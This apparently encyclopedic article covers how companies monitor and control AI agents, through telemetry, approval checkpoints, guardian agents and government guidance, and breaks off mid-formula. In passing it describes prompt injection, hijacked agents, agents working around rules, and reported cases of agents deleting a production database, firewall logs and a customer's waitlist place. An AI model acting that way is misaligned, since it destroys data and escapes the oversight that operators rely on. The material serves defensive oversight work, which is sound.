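# Enterprise AI security: how companies divide responsibility between automated monitoring and people

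## AI agents in a company, how they are monitored, and who is involved

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to plan and take actions through software tools, with little or no human input at each step. Companies use agents to write and deploy code, query databases, answer customers and change records in live systems. To secure its agents, a company needs to know which ones it runs, what each one does and on whose authority, and be able to stop one that goes wrong. Software and people share this work, and there is no settled view on how to divide it.

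### Agents, chatbots and fixed automation

A chatbot's mistakes affect the world only when a person acts on its text, whereas an agent acts directly. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a shift from simple question-and-answer machines to products that execute code, manage files and complete tasks across several applications. Anthropic also warns that with less human oversight, an agent has more room to misread what the user wanted.

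Ordinary automation also acts without a person present. For decades, companies have run scripts that pay approved invoices overnight. But a programmer wrote the script's steps in advance, and anyone can read them. An agent's model picks each step after seeing the result of the last one, so nobody has the full list until the task is over. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the records software emits while it runs. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* (GenAI is short for generative AI) similarly defines an agent as a model with access to tools and the ability to plan and execute a task in a self-directed way. The project labels fixed sequences "workflows", and many real products are workflows that include an agent.

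Most of an agent's actions are harmless, such as reading a file, searching or calling the model again. A consequential action, such as a payment, a deployment or a deletion, is one that changes something outside the agent's own workspace.

This example uses a hypothetical company with 200 agents. Each agent logs 5,000 steps a day, where a step is one call to a model or one use of a tool, and 40 of those steps are consequential actions. Across the company, that makes 1,000,000 steps and 8,000 consequential actions a day, and four employees review them. These round figures are illustrative and don't come from a survey.

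### Why a test before release does not settle the matter

Developers usually test a version of their software, release it, and rely on it to behave as it did in testing. This works because the same code takes nearly the same path when given the same input. An agent may take a different path when it runs the same task again. IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb*, a trade-press report on a monitoring product, relays the vendor's similar claim that agent workflows are non-deterministic and have many steps, and that older monitoring tools were not designed for either.

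The agent's parts also change after release. IBM's *Advancing AI operations with AI Agent and LLM Observability* (2026) lists models, prompts and workflows as parts that keep changing in production. Sometimes the company does not make the change itself. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) points out that a program can request a model by its general name and get a response from a particular dated version. OpenTelemetry therefore records the model requested and the model that responded in separate fields.

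Another risk comes from what the agent reads. A customer can email a support agent text that contains instructions for it, which is called prompt injection, and a test set cannot include emails that have not been written yet. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a problem that would remain even if every action passed its test. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and permission to send messages outside the company. Each action is acceptable alone, but an agent that does one after the other can leak the file's contents.

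IBM and Honeycomb sell monitoring software, and Tallam works at Kamiwaza, an enterprise AI vendor, so none of them has a reason to understate the problem. Much of the argument, however, does not depend on their authority. If a company tests an agent on one model version in March and runs it on another in June, it has not tested the version in use. Testing is still useful, and IBM advises repeating evaluations at regular intervals or after a change of model or prompt. But test results go out of date, so the company also needs a way to know what the agent does between tests.

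### Visibility, observability and enforcement

The analyst firm KuppingerCole, which is preparing a comparison of vendors in this market, distinguishes three abilities that are easy to confuse. Visibility means that the company knows an agent exists. Observability means that it can use telemetry, the records that agents and the systems around them emit while running, to reconstruct what an agent did, on whose authority and why. Enforcement means that the company can block an action, suspend the agent or require a person's approval while the action is still pending. KuppingerCole warns that a company that buys detection without enforcement is paying a lot for a tool that only displays problems.

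Suppose the invented company's refund agent refunds the same order twice. With visibility alone, the company knows that it has a refund agent. With observability, it can find out that the agent's order lookup returned an out-of-date record after the first refund. Enforcement would have blocked the second refund before it was issued.

Older monitoring tools usually measure errors and response times, so they can miss an agent's failure that affects neither. *AI agent observability*, a guide from the error-tracking vendor Sentry, gives an example in which the monitoring tool reports that a request succeeded in 4.2 seconds. The agent made five model calls during that request, and on the third it picked the wrong tool, got outdated information and then summarised it accurately.

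### The monitoring pipeline, step by step

Monitoring starts with an agent inventory, a current list of the company's agents with their owners, permissions and purposes. KuppingerCole says the inventory should also record each agent's lifecycle state (in testing, live or retired) and include a mechanism that flags an agent as orphaned as soon as its owner leaves the company. Permissions are hard to fill in because most agents hold none of their own. They inherit access through a service account (a login that belongs to a program) or through a grant that an employee once approved. In *Why AI auditability is what every security leader should be talking about*, Soin describes joining the software company Smartsheet as security chief and finding AI tools already embedded in people's work, some approved and some not. Soin advises looking for agents through the access tokens and keys they use,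 which also finds agents whose builders never registered them.

Each agent then needs an identity that can be traced to a person. OpenTelemetry's agent conventions provide fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation in which it is working. None of these fields identifies a person, so the product that runs the agent has to supply that information. Niemi, writing for the monitoring vendor Elastic, reports that every event from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, carries the user's email address and organisation, along with identifiers for the session and the prompt. According to the log documentation of Panther, a security-monitoring vendor, the "user_id" field in Claude Code's records is a random anonymous identifier for the machine, and the account identifier is in a different field. An investigator who searches on "user_id" will therefore identify a machine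 rather than a person. Panther's documentation also describes a prompt identifier that links one user instruction to all the events it triggered, which is probably the most useful field when something has gone wrong.

Identity gets harder when agents call other agents. Suppose a clerk may look up orders and issue refunds of up to $200. The clerk instructs a planning agent, which passes the job to a second agent, which runs on a service account able to refund any amount. A check that looks only at the most recent caller sees the service account and lets a $5,000 refund through. Tallam's remedy is to treat the whole chain as the party asking for permission, and to allow only what every member of the chain may do:

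effective authority = clerk's permissions ∩ planning agent's permissions ∩ second agent's permissions

The symbol ∩ means "what these have in common". Expired permissions drop out, and the $5,000 refund fails because the clerk could not have issued it. KuppingerCole makes the same point about record-keeping, where a system that maps only the first handover will not show who is accountable at later ones.

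With identity settled, the company can record traces. A trace is the linked record of one agent task, from instruction through each model call and tool call to the result. It consists of spans, each of which is the timed record of one operation and points to the operation that started it. Under OpenTelemetry's current conventions a refund might look like this:

```
invoke_agent refund-assistant            (INTERNAL)
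│     gen_ai.agent.id = agent-117
│     gen_ai.conversation.id = conv-5521
│     user.email = (work address of the clerk)
│
├── chat model-a                         (CLIENT)
├── execute_tool look_up_order           (INTERNAL)
├── chat model-a                         (CLIENT)
├── execute_tool issue_refund            (INTERNAL)   <- consequential action
└── chat model-a                         (CLIENT)
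```

The top line covers the whole task, and the lines beneath it show what happened in sequence: the model decides to look up the order, the lookup runs, the model reads the result and decides on a refund, the refund runs, and the model writes its answer to the clerk. INTERNAL marks work inside the company's own program, and CLIENT marks a call to an outside service, here the model provider. The email line is added in the style of Claude Code because the agent conventions have no such field. By the invented company's definitions, one of this task's five steps was consequential, compared with an average of one in 125.

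The trace doesn't include the refund amount or a reason. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that, by default, instrumentation records details such as model names, token counts (a measure of the text processed) and durations, but leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they can contain sensitive data. A company that keeps the default settings can therefore see what an agent did but very little about why. It can attach the full text to each span, but then everyone with access to the traces can read the customers' messages. For production systems with sensitive data or heavy volume, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference on the span.

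When an agent reaches a tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, the agent and the tool's server produce separate traces with nothing to join them. OpenTelemetry's MCP conventions use a shared trace identifier to place the server's span under the agent's, but this works only if both sides pass the identifier along.

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are not yet a finished standard. The project set up its generative AI group in April 2024, and every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the conventions, according to Greptime, which sells a database for telemetry. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) notes that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they were still marked "Development" there and the repository had no official release. Existing tools keep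 emitting the old field names unless someone switches them over. Two agents in the same company can therefore record the same event under different field names, and a detection rule written for one will miss the event from the other.

Built-in support for monitoring also varies by agent. OpenTelemetry's walkthrough lists Microsoft's VS Code Copilot as exporting traces, metrics and events, OpenAI's Codex as exporting log events and metrics, and Claude Code as exporting metrics and events, with traces in beta. Anthropic did not add trace export for agents that customers build on its platform until October 2026, also as a beta, according to Smith's *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (2026). Where an agent lacks built-in support, the company's engineers have to add it. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic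 Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes "substantial engineering time" for each new agent framework. OpenTelemetry has been testing whether a team of agents could do much of this work, with engineers reviewing the plan and the resulting code.

The records are then collected in one place, where a security team can search all 200 agents at once and compare them. This also keeps each agent from reaching its own records, provided it has no rights over the store. Somebody has to turn collection on; for example, Anthropic states that Cowork, its agent for office work, exports no data until an administrator sets a destination. In the store, an agent that isn't sending records looks the same as an idle one, so the set-up needs its own check. For Claude Code, Anthropic suggests starting a session and seeing whether the session count arrives.

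A million steps a day is nearly twelve a second, too many for people to read, so companies use detection rules to pick out the ones that deserve attention. Some rules are fixed, such as one that raises an alert when an agent uses a tool not listed in its inventory entry. Others compare an agent's activity with its own past. If agent 117 normally makes 40 refunds a day and has made 40 by nine in the morning, something has changed, though the cause may only be a product recall. IBM and KuppingerCole both recommend such baselines, and KuppingerCole says they should be good enough to catch prompt injection and hijacked agents. Rules can also cover sequences of steps, such as an agent opening a confidential file and then sending a message outside the company. How often these rules fail to raise an alert when they should is disputed.

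A span normally leaves the agent's program once the operation has ended, so a rule that reads the central store can detect the refund only after the money has gone. The rule can then alert a person or cut the agent off before its next action. To block an action, the company has to place a check in front of the tool, so that the call cannot run until the check returns. Automated supervision is software that checks agents' actions as they happen and can block, pause or escalate them.

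Tallam proposes six responses to an agent's action besides allowing or refusing it: pause the agent, escalate to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until some condition holds, or roll back something already done. In Tallam's reference implementation, the decision itself took a few millionths of a second, which suggests that the check need not slow an agent down, though Tallam has yet to test the full system against live agents. Any such check also needs a rule for what happens when it fails. Cowork has a mode in which an automated classifier judges the agent's tool calls, and Anthropic documents that Cowork denies the call when the classifier cannot run. That is the safe choice, but work that depends on those calls stops while the classifier is down.

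### The people

The refund agent's business owner is the head of customer service, whose process it serves and whose budget takes the loss. The development manager is responsible for the output of the software team that built the agent, including any code the team's own agents wrote. A platform team runs the shared infrastructure, such as credentials, deployment and often the telemetry collector. Security operations staff read and investigate the alerts. The chief information security officer (CISO), who is in charge of the company's security, sets the requirements every agent must meet before it can access live systems. Internal audit is independent of these teams and checks whether the controls did what their owners claim. It needs what KuppingerCole calls "a report and not just a log file". Companies differ on which of these people should run the pipeline.

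Much of the debate about people's roles in monitoring AI agents relies on a distinction from management practice between responsibility and accountability. The responsible person does the work, and the accountable person answers for the outcome. If an AI agent that handles refunds pays a customer twice, a security analyst may be responsible for missing the alert, while the head of customer service is accountable for the money. Several people can share responsibility for a task, but companies and their advisers disagree about whether people can share accountability without losing it.

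Soin suggests treating each agent as a new kind of "employee", with a defined role, a scope of authority and a chain of accountability. The comparison is useful for role and scope but fails for accountability, because an agent has no job to lose and no standing before a regulator, so the chain has to end at a person. Soin's test is whether the company can answer the question a board or regulator would ask after a bad outcome: "Who approved this, how, when, and why?" To answer it, a company needs decision rights, the written assignment of who may approve, limit or stop an agent. It also needs someone with stop authority, which is both the right and the technical means to halt an agent at once. An analyst who is permitted to stop the refund agent but lacks the credentials to revoke its access at two in the morning does not have stop authority.

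A human in the loop must approve an action before the agent can take it, while a human on the loop watches the agent act and can intervene. If every consequential action in the invented company needed approval, its four reviewers would receive 8,000 requests a day, or 2,000 each. Letting the agents proceed while the reviewers watch would remove the queue, but a wrong payment may then go out before anyone has looked at it.

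Most companies will end up with a mix of automatic and human approval. Soin recommends writing down which decisions need human sign-off and revisiting the list every six months, because an action that looks low-risk today may look different once an agent performs it at scale. Records can show how decisions are actually approved, whatever the company's policy. Claude Code's telemetry, as Niemi describes it, marks each tool decision as approved automatically or by the user. Agents seem to be stopping less often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions with the company's own products, found that Claude Code was working autonomously for longer.

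## The case for human approval of consequential actions

Advocates of human approval want a person to decide on an agent's most important actions before they take effect. Singapore's government and the cyber agencies of five countries recommend this for actions that could do serious harm or would be hard to reverse, and leave room for agents to do lower-risk work alone. They argue that some harm is permanent, that an approval leaves a record of who decided, and that an agent should prove reliable before a company lets it act unsupervised.

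### Harm that nobody can undo

GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes a small case from Australia in which an AI assistant changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not reverse it. Good telemetry would have shown what happened, but only after the other customer had lost their place.

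Restoring a company's own records does not always undo an action. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), compares an agent that schedules meetings with one that emails outsiders. The scheduling agent can rebook a meeting it got wrong, but the other agent cannot take back an email it has sent. A contract or a sale is also hard to reverse, because it creates obligations to someone else.

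Simple arithmetic shows when an approval is worth its cost. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong and L the loss if it is. Let u be the share of that loss the company can undo afterwards, d the share of wrong actions a reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Approval pays when:

```
p × d × (1 − u) × L > c
```

Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are wrong, a reviewer catches 80% of those, and a two-minute review costs $1. If an agent enters the wrong delivery date, the company might lose $20 but recover 90% of it by correcting the date. Reviewing that action saves less than two cents on average. Reviewing a $180 refund that the company could not recover saves $1.44, slightly more than the review costs. If an agent could delete a table of live customer data that has no backup, at a loss of $500,000, the review saves $4,000. These invented figures show why approval suits some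 actions far better than others. The argument depends on reviewers catching errors, because approval saves nothing if they approve everything. How reliably they catch errors in practice is disputed.

### A record of who decided

When several agents work on one task, a company may be unable to tell why it went wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber agencies, gives the example of a payment approval system in which one agent plans, another retrieves information and a third executes. If a payment is wrong, scattered logs and opaque reasoning make it hard to identify which agent or design choice caused the error. A human approval step puts a person at a known point in the process.

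Sure (2026) works through an example of an approval step in *CAGE-1*, an independent technical report on judging whether agents are ready for use. A finance agent receives a request to pay a registered vendor $75,000. The employee who asked may create payment requests, but company policy requires a finance approver for anything above $50,000. The agent prepares the payment, and the surrounding software holds it. The agent's memory shows that the company has paid this vendor before, but that does not count as permission. The software then writes a receipt recording the requester's identity and role, the policy version, the failed condition and the time. Once a finance approver agrees, the same request goes through, and a new receipt links the approval to the earlier refusal.

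With those receipts, the company could answer most of Soin's question about who approved an action, how, when and why. The receipts would include the reason only if the approver wrote it down, which IMDA suggests requiring for high-risk actions. Such records also help where the law requires human oversight, as the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. The payment case is hypothetical, so it shows how a control could work but not how often it prevents a loss.

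A named approver may also know too little to judge the request. IMDA points to people who "vibe code", or have an agent write software from plain-language instructions. They may lack the engineering knowledge to tell whether the code is sound. If someone without that knowledge approves a deployment, the company can record who approved it, but the approval is not a meaningful review.

### Singapore's framework

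Singapore's framework covers how a company should choose uses for agents, keep people accountable, apply technical controls and prepare users. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May 2026 and updated it on 5 June, after feedback from more than 60 companies. It says that organisations and the people who oversee agents remain accountable for what the agents do, and illustrates how a company might allocate the work:

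| Group | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Key decision-makers | Board members, executives, department leaders | Set goals, permitted uses and limits on data access; decide how to manage risk and escalate problems |
| Product teams | Product managers, designers, engineers | Design, build and test agents; monitor them after release; teach users |
| Cybersecurity teams | Chief security officer, security specialists, penetration testers | Set baseline safeguards and secure templates; model threats and attack the system to find weaknesses |
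| Users | Employees who use agents' output | Use agents responsibly, complete training, report faults |

Under this split, product teams monitor agents after release and security teams set the minimum safeguards. The development manager would therefore run much of the daily oversight, on terms the CISO sets.

PwC Singapore, the professional services firm, contributed an example of a narrower split of responsibility, for a system of three agents that drafts sections of internal reports. The owner of the use case remains accountable for responsible use and confirms that the system serves a legitimate purpose. A technology risk team advises on controls, and an internal group called AI Factory builds and monitors the system. Subject specialists must check and approve the drafts before using them, so the reviewers are people who can recognise a mistake.

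IMDA recommends approval checkpoints before high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in healthcare, and before irreversible ones, such as permanently deleting data, making payments or sending messages. It also recommends a checkpoint when an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own rules, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

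An approval request should be short and make the risk clear, because a reviewer will struggle to judge pages of raw logs. Approving or rejecting is enough for simple database access. For a complicated plan, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the plan before the agent proceeds. Engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent use its coding agent, CodeBuddy, which adds a plain-language explanation to complex commands. In one example, the explanation is that the command will back up a database, compress the copy and leave the original unchanged.

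CodeBuddy is also an example of how companies trade scrutiny for convenience. It reads files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can be permanent for that project or command. Permanent approval avoids many interruptions, but the person gives it without knowing the circumstances in which the agent will later run the command. Tencent partly addresses this by watching for suspicious commands and asking again, even when an engineer has already approved a similar one.

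IMDA recommends that companies check whether approvals work by tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Few rejections may mean reviewers are rubber-stamping requests, and very short response times may mean they are tired or trust the agent too much. Companies can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

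These measures are useful warnings, but they cannot show on their own whether reviewers catch the agents' mistakes. Suppose one of the invented company's reviewers rejects two of 2,000 requests. The agents may have made only two mistakes, or the reviewer may have missed 20 others. The company could find out by planting requests that should be refused and counting how many the reviewer stops, which would also give it a value for d in the formula above. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA proposes a related test in which a company attempts forbidden actions before deployment to check that its restrictions and human approvals work.

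IMDA adds automated monitoring because it considers continuous human oversight of all agent work impractical at scale. Agents act too quickly for people to catch every unauthorised step, and asking people to watch constantly makes them less attentive. IMDA suggests using alerts, checking for unusual behaviour, and having one agent monitor another. Low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones may halt the agent until a person assesses the problem.

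Software also has to enforce the approvals. In its OpenClaw advice, IMDA prefers controls in the system to instructions in the agent's prompt, since an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction. If the approver is unreachable, or the agent attempts a kind of action that no approval rule covers, the system should refuse by default.

### The Five Eyes guidance

The Five Eyes are Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, which share intelligence. Their guidance appeared on 1 May 2026. CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, lists itself, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber centres of the other four countries as its publishers. The guidance sorts the risks of agents into five categories and illustrates each with a scenario:

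- **Privilege:** A procurement agent has broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments.
- **Design and configuration:** A customer support agent relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up. An attacker who controls an outside component exploits them, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.
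- **Behaviour:** Someone asks an agent that installs security patches to "clean up the firewall logs" as well. It deletes them because its permissions allow it to.
- **Structural:** Closely linked agents keep handing unclear tasks to one another until the system is overloaded. They then accept one another's false outputs as true.
- **Accountability:** Several agents produce a wrong payment or record, and nobody can establish which decision caused it.

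Human approval would help with some of these failures more than others. A person asked to approve deleting firewall logs would have a good chance of noticing the problem. The structural failure is harder to stop this way because it builds up through many small exchanges that no company could reasonably send for approval.

The agencies ask companies to write down who owns the risk and who is legally accountable, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly. They also want a single audit log covering all exchanges between agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording agents' internal steps as well as their inputs and outputs, and flagging any mismatch between an agent's stated plan and its actions. They advise using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs, and preventing agents from altering those logs. In follow-up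 advice on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) also listed mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents, which provide the technical part of stop authority.

The joint guidance is strictest on human control. System designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. A person must approve high-impact actions, such as resetting systems, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records, before the agent takes them. The system should hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The agencies also advise testing whether agents can get around safeguards, including the human approval process.

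The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. They still want people to approve high-impact actions, in case an agent cleared for low-risk work moves into riskier activities on its own. Singapore's framework is more permissive. In one of its case studies, a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company, handles salary payments within limits that the human resources director sets before each monthly run.

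Both documents rely mainly on expert judgement. The Five Eyes scenarios are hypothetical, and Singapore's case studies come from companies describing their own systems. The agencies acknowledge that the field is immature, and they want companies to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency until standards and testing methods improve.

### Sorting actions by consequence and reversibility

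A company that accepts this case still has to decide which actions need approval. Sure suggests automating some, requiring confirmation or dual approval for others, and never delegating the rest. The report names these classes without giving rules for assigning actions to them. IMDA and the Five Eyes agencies supply much of what is missing, since both tell companies to assess an action's potential impact, the likelihood of error and whether anyone can reverse it. Applied to the invented company, the classes might look like this:

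| Class | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | An agent changes the delivery date on an open order | Staff can change it back, and a mistake costs little |
| Confirmed | The refund agent pays a customer $180 | The money may be gone for good, but the amount is small, so one person confirms |
| Doubly approved | A coding agent deletes an old table from the live customer database | The loss could be severe and permanent, so the development manager and a platform engineer must both agree |
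| Never delegated | Giving an agent wider permissions | A mistake would weaken the limits on every later action, so a person makes the change by hand |

In the table, "double approval" means that two people must agree. The Five Eyes guidance instead recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by several agents and a person for high-stakes ones. A second agent costs less than a second person, but two agents that run on the same model may make the same mistake.

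Dayos, a Singapore-based company that sells office automation software, used a similar method on its own IT requests. For each type of request, it asked how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a fix, but an engineer must approve it. The agent may not touch the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and changes to security or permissions. According to the IMDA case study, the change saves Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees for its old ticketing system. The study doesn't include an error rate, and Dayos has an interest in showing that its product works.

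If the invented company's 8,000 daily actions split the same way, 4,800 would run automatically and 2,400 would need approval. Each of the four reviewers would then have 600 requests a day instead of 2,000, which allows 48 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Staff would also have to carry out the other 800 actions themselves. The real split would probably be less favourable, because Dayos's easiest requests include status inquiries, which change nothing. Sorting greatly shortens the queue, but may not leave enough time for careful review.

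Sorting actions one at a time also leaves gaps. If refunds above $200 needed a second approver, an agent could still issue three $180 refunds to the same customer without approval. The company would have to limit the total refunded over a period as well as each payment. Tallam's example of the leaked confidential file shows the same gap, so the company also needs rules about sequences of actions.

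### Letting an agent earn more freedom

Advocates of approval generally expect some of it to be temporary. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, argues this in *Reimagine 2026*, a report based on interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations in 23 industries over nine months. According to *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026), AWS advises companies to begin with human approval, give an agent more autonomy only once it has proved reliable, and keep the option of reducing that autonomy again. "Treat it like probation for a new hire," the AWS report recommends. It also advises setting security limits outside the agent, because an agent may misread or work around rules given to it directly.

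AWS profits when companies put more agents to work. Mynavi News' *AWS白幡社長「AIエージェントを使いこなせるのは『フライホイール』を持つ企業」* (2026), a Japanese report on an AWS event in June, describes a service that creates an agent with three calls to AWS's software. At the same event, an AWS executive said that trust must be earned and described security tools that start in a learning mode and later switch to acting automatically. The probation advice therefore fits what AWS sells. The confidential interviews, each 45 to 60 minutes long, show what executives believe about agents but do not measure whether agents on probation cause fewer losses.

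Slow reviews can undermine approval. According to the interviews, some organisations still apply reviews designed for six-month IT projects to work that takes days, and some teams stop asking for permission when a two-week experiment has to wait a month for it. These reviews cover projects rather than single actions, but staff might also avoid a slow queue for actions by giving agents broad standing permissions.

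The governments also advise releasing agents gradually. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports the Australian advice that autonomy should increase only as confidence and assurance measures mature. GovTech, the Singapore agency that builds digital public services, began releasing coding agents gradually in October 2025. It first limited them to its own employees and lower-risk systems and barred connections to outside tools through MCP. It is now extending them to other agencies and will allow approved connections in stages. GovTech has also reduced the number of approvals by letting agents run some commands inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage they can do. Some of the agents' added autonomy therefore comes from tighter containment rather than from their record.

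The comparison with a new employee no longer holds when the supplier replaces the agent's model, because the agent's record and test results come from the earlier version. IMDA says a model update may call for a full governance review, so a company following the probation approach should consider restoring approvals until the new version has its own record.

A good record also takes time to establish. If reviewers find no mistakes in n actions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The refund agent would need about 3,000 refunds without a mistake to support a claim of fewer than one error in 1,000. At 40 refunds a day, that would take 75 days, provided that the agent stayed the same and reviewers caught every error. An agent that deletes a database table once a month would need 250 years. Probation can justify lifting approval from small, frequent actions,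 but a company will never see enough rare, destructive actions to justify lifting approval from them based on the agent's record.

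## The case for automated supervision within limits set by people

Supporters of automated supervision want software to check agents' actions as they happen. People would decide what agents may do, handle the cases that software cannot settle, and answer for the consequences. Most supporters would still have a person approve the few actions that could do serious, permanent harm. They object to relying on human approval for everything else, because a company can add agents much faster than it can add reviewers.

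*Securing AI-native systems beyond human-in-the-loop controls*, from the technology consultancy Thoughtworks, compares a reviewer who checks 10 outputs a day with one who faces 100,000. The first can read closely and push back, but the second approves whatever arrives. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, argues with an example from aerospace and defence that a company's strategy has already failed if it depends on a person noticing a 0.05 mm deviation in a 10,000-line agent log. The association recommends that people audit the rules and guardrails rather than individual transactions.

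Setting a limit is also a human decision, and people can make it under better conditions than they have when approving individual requests. The invented company's head of customer service can consult the finance team and look at past losses before capping refunds at $200, while a reviewer with 2,000 requests a day has about 14 seconds for each. That one cap governs thousands of payments, and software applies it to every refund, including those made overnight.

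### The argument at Black Hat 2026

In its coverage of the 2026 Black Hat security conference, TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reported that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands and that keeping a human in the loop, though common, is not always the right measure. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) described a more moderate position among security leaders at the conference, who wanted each agent to have its own identity, task-specific permissions, monitoring and an audit trail, with human oversight for high-risk actions.

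According to SC Media (2026), Ben Hanson of Zenity, which sells security software for agents, argued that permissions are too crude a control. He compared privilege to a volume knob and agency to a mixing board with eight sliders, including trust, intent and authority. A permission check establishes whether an agent may delete a database, but not whether the deletion is part of its task. Hanson cited a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and backups in nine seconds. He blamed controls that governed each step separately, and wanted the system to trust the agent less as the chain of actions continued. A person watching a screen could not have stepped in within nine seconds, so supporters of automated supervision want software to decide when to intervene.

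Jeff Pollard and Heidi Shey, analysts at the research firm Forrester, similarly said in their briefing that agents can cause harm without any single step seeming malicious (Forrester, 2026). Security teams therefore need telemetry from instruction to outcome, and ways to recognise when an agent's behaviour departs from its authorised objective. Forrester added that without more precise terms, "securing intent" will become ordinary monitoring under a new name.

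Other speakers stressed the role people would keep. Jon Oltsik of theCUBE Research said in SiliconANGLE's *agentic AI security requires human oversight* (2026) that the scale and speed of agents were unprecedented, but that companies with a strategy were managing. He wanted more careful thought about where the human in the loop belongs, and said people would still have to make decisions. Chris Inglis, a former US National Cyber Director, said people must be confident that they are "the supported and accountable entity".

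Many of the people making this argument sell automated alternatives to human review. SiliconANGLE's *Agent security in focus for Delinea* (2026), for example, features Delinea's chief executive discussing how to authorise agents' actions in real time. ISG (2026), a research and advisory firm, observed that providers of identity, observability, data and automation products were all competing at Black Hat to become the "control plane", the central system through which a company governs its automated security. A company can check the claim about volume against its own action counts, but it would need test results to check a claim that a product catches harmful actions.

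### Guardian agents

Gartner, a firm that advises companies on buying technology, uses the term "guardian agents" for AI-based supervisors of other AI systems. They are one form of automated supervision, which also includes simple fixed rules. Gartner (2025) divides them by use:

- **Reviewers** check AI-generated content for accuracy and acceptable use. One might read the refund agent's reply before the customer gets it.
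- **Monitors** track agents' actions so that a person or another AI system can follow up. One might flag a sudden rise in refunds.
- **Protectors** adjust or block actions and permissions while the agent is running. One might stop a second refund on the same order.

Gartner analyst Avivah Litan argues that companies need guardian agents because people "cannot keep up" with errors and malicious activity in systems of many fast-moving agents. Only the guardian agents called protectors provide enforcement in KuppingerCole's sense, so a company that buys a guardian agent needs to know which kind it is getting.

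Gartner followed this with a market guide in February 2026, which Orchid Security, an identity-security vendor, summarized in The Hacker News (2026). The guide calls for an independent layer of guardian agents that works across a company's clouds, platforms and identity systems. According to Orchid, a cloud provider can supervise agents inside its own systems but loses control once they call tools or pass work elsewhere. The available designs have different gaps. A gateway can check every action that passes through it, but teams may route their agents around it. A module inside an agent platform can act quickly but covers only that platform. Standalone products gather records from everywhere, but many observe more than they intervene.

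Guardian agents could introduce errors and vulnerabilities of their own, so Gartner advises companies to monitor them in real time and keep unalterable, timestamped logs of what they do (IT Brew, 2026). Gartner estimates that companies now spend less than 1% of their agent budgets on guardian agents and expects 5–7% by 2028. Its forecasts cover how much companies will buy, not whether the products prevent losses. Gartner's guide describes most deployments as prototypes or pilots. Deloitte, a consultancy, says it has tested all three kinds in lending operations.

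### The CASE framework

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how people and automated supervision should fit together. It divides the oversight of agents into four layers and assigns an established discipline to each: control theory, complex adaptive systems, supervisory cybernetics and engineering operations. The name CASE comes from these disciplines.

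| Layer | What it covers | Discipline | Question for the invented company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A single agent | Control theory | Can staff see the refund agent drifting from its task and bring it back? |
| 2 | Interacting agents | Complex adaptive systems | Can one agent's mistake spread to the others? |
| 3 | People and the agents they supervise | Supervisory cybernetics | Can four reviewers cope with what 200 agents do? |
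| 4 | The whole fleet | Engineering operations | Do bad decisions lead to tighter limits? |

Control theory covers machines that correct themselves, such as a thermostat that turns on the heater when a room falls below a set temperature. For an agent, the set temperature is the user's instruction, the thermometer is telemetry, and the heater is anything that can change the agent's course, such as a revised prompt or a revoked tool. The telemetry has to show the ways the agent can drift, and the company has to be able to return the agent to a safe state from any situation it can reach. Telukunta and colleagues would also feed the result of each check back into the agent's planning, so that it revises its plan instead of retrying a blocked action.

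Supervising every agent well on its own is not enough, because agents share data and tools. The framework therefore adds the risk from interactions to the agents' individual risks:

```
total risk = sum of each agent's own risk
           + risk from each pair's interactions
           + risk from interactions in larger groups
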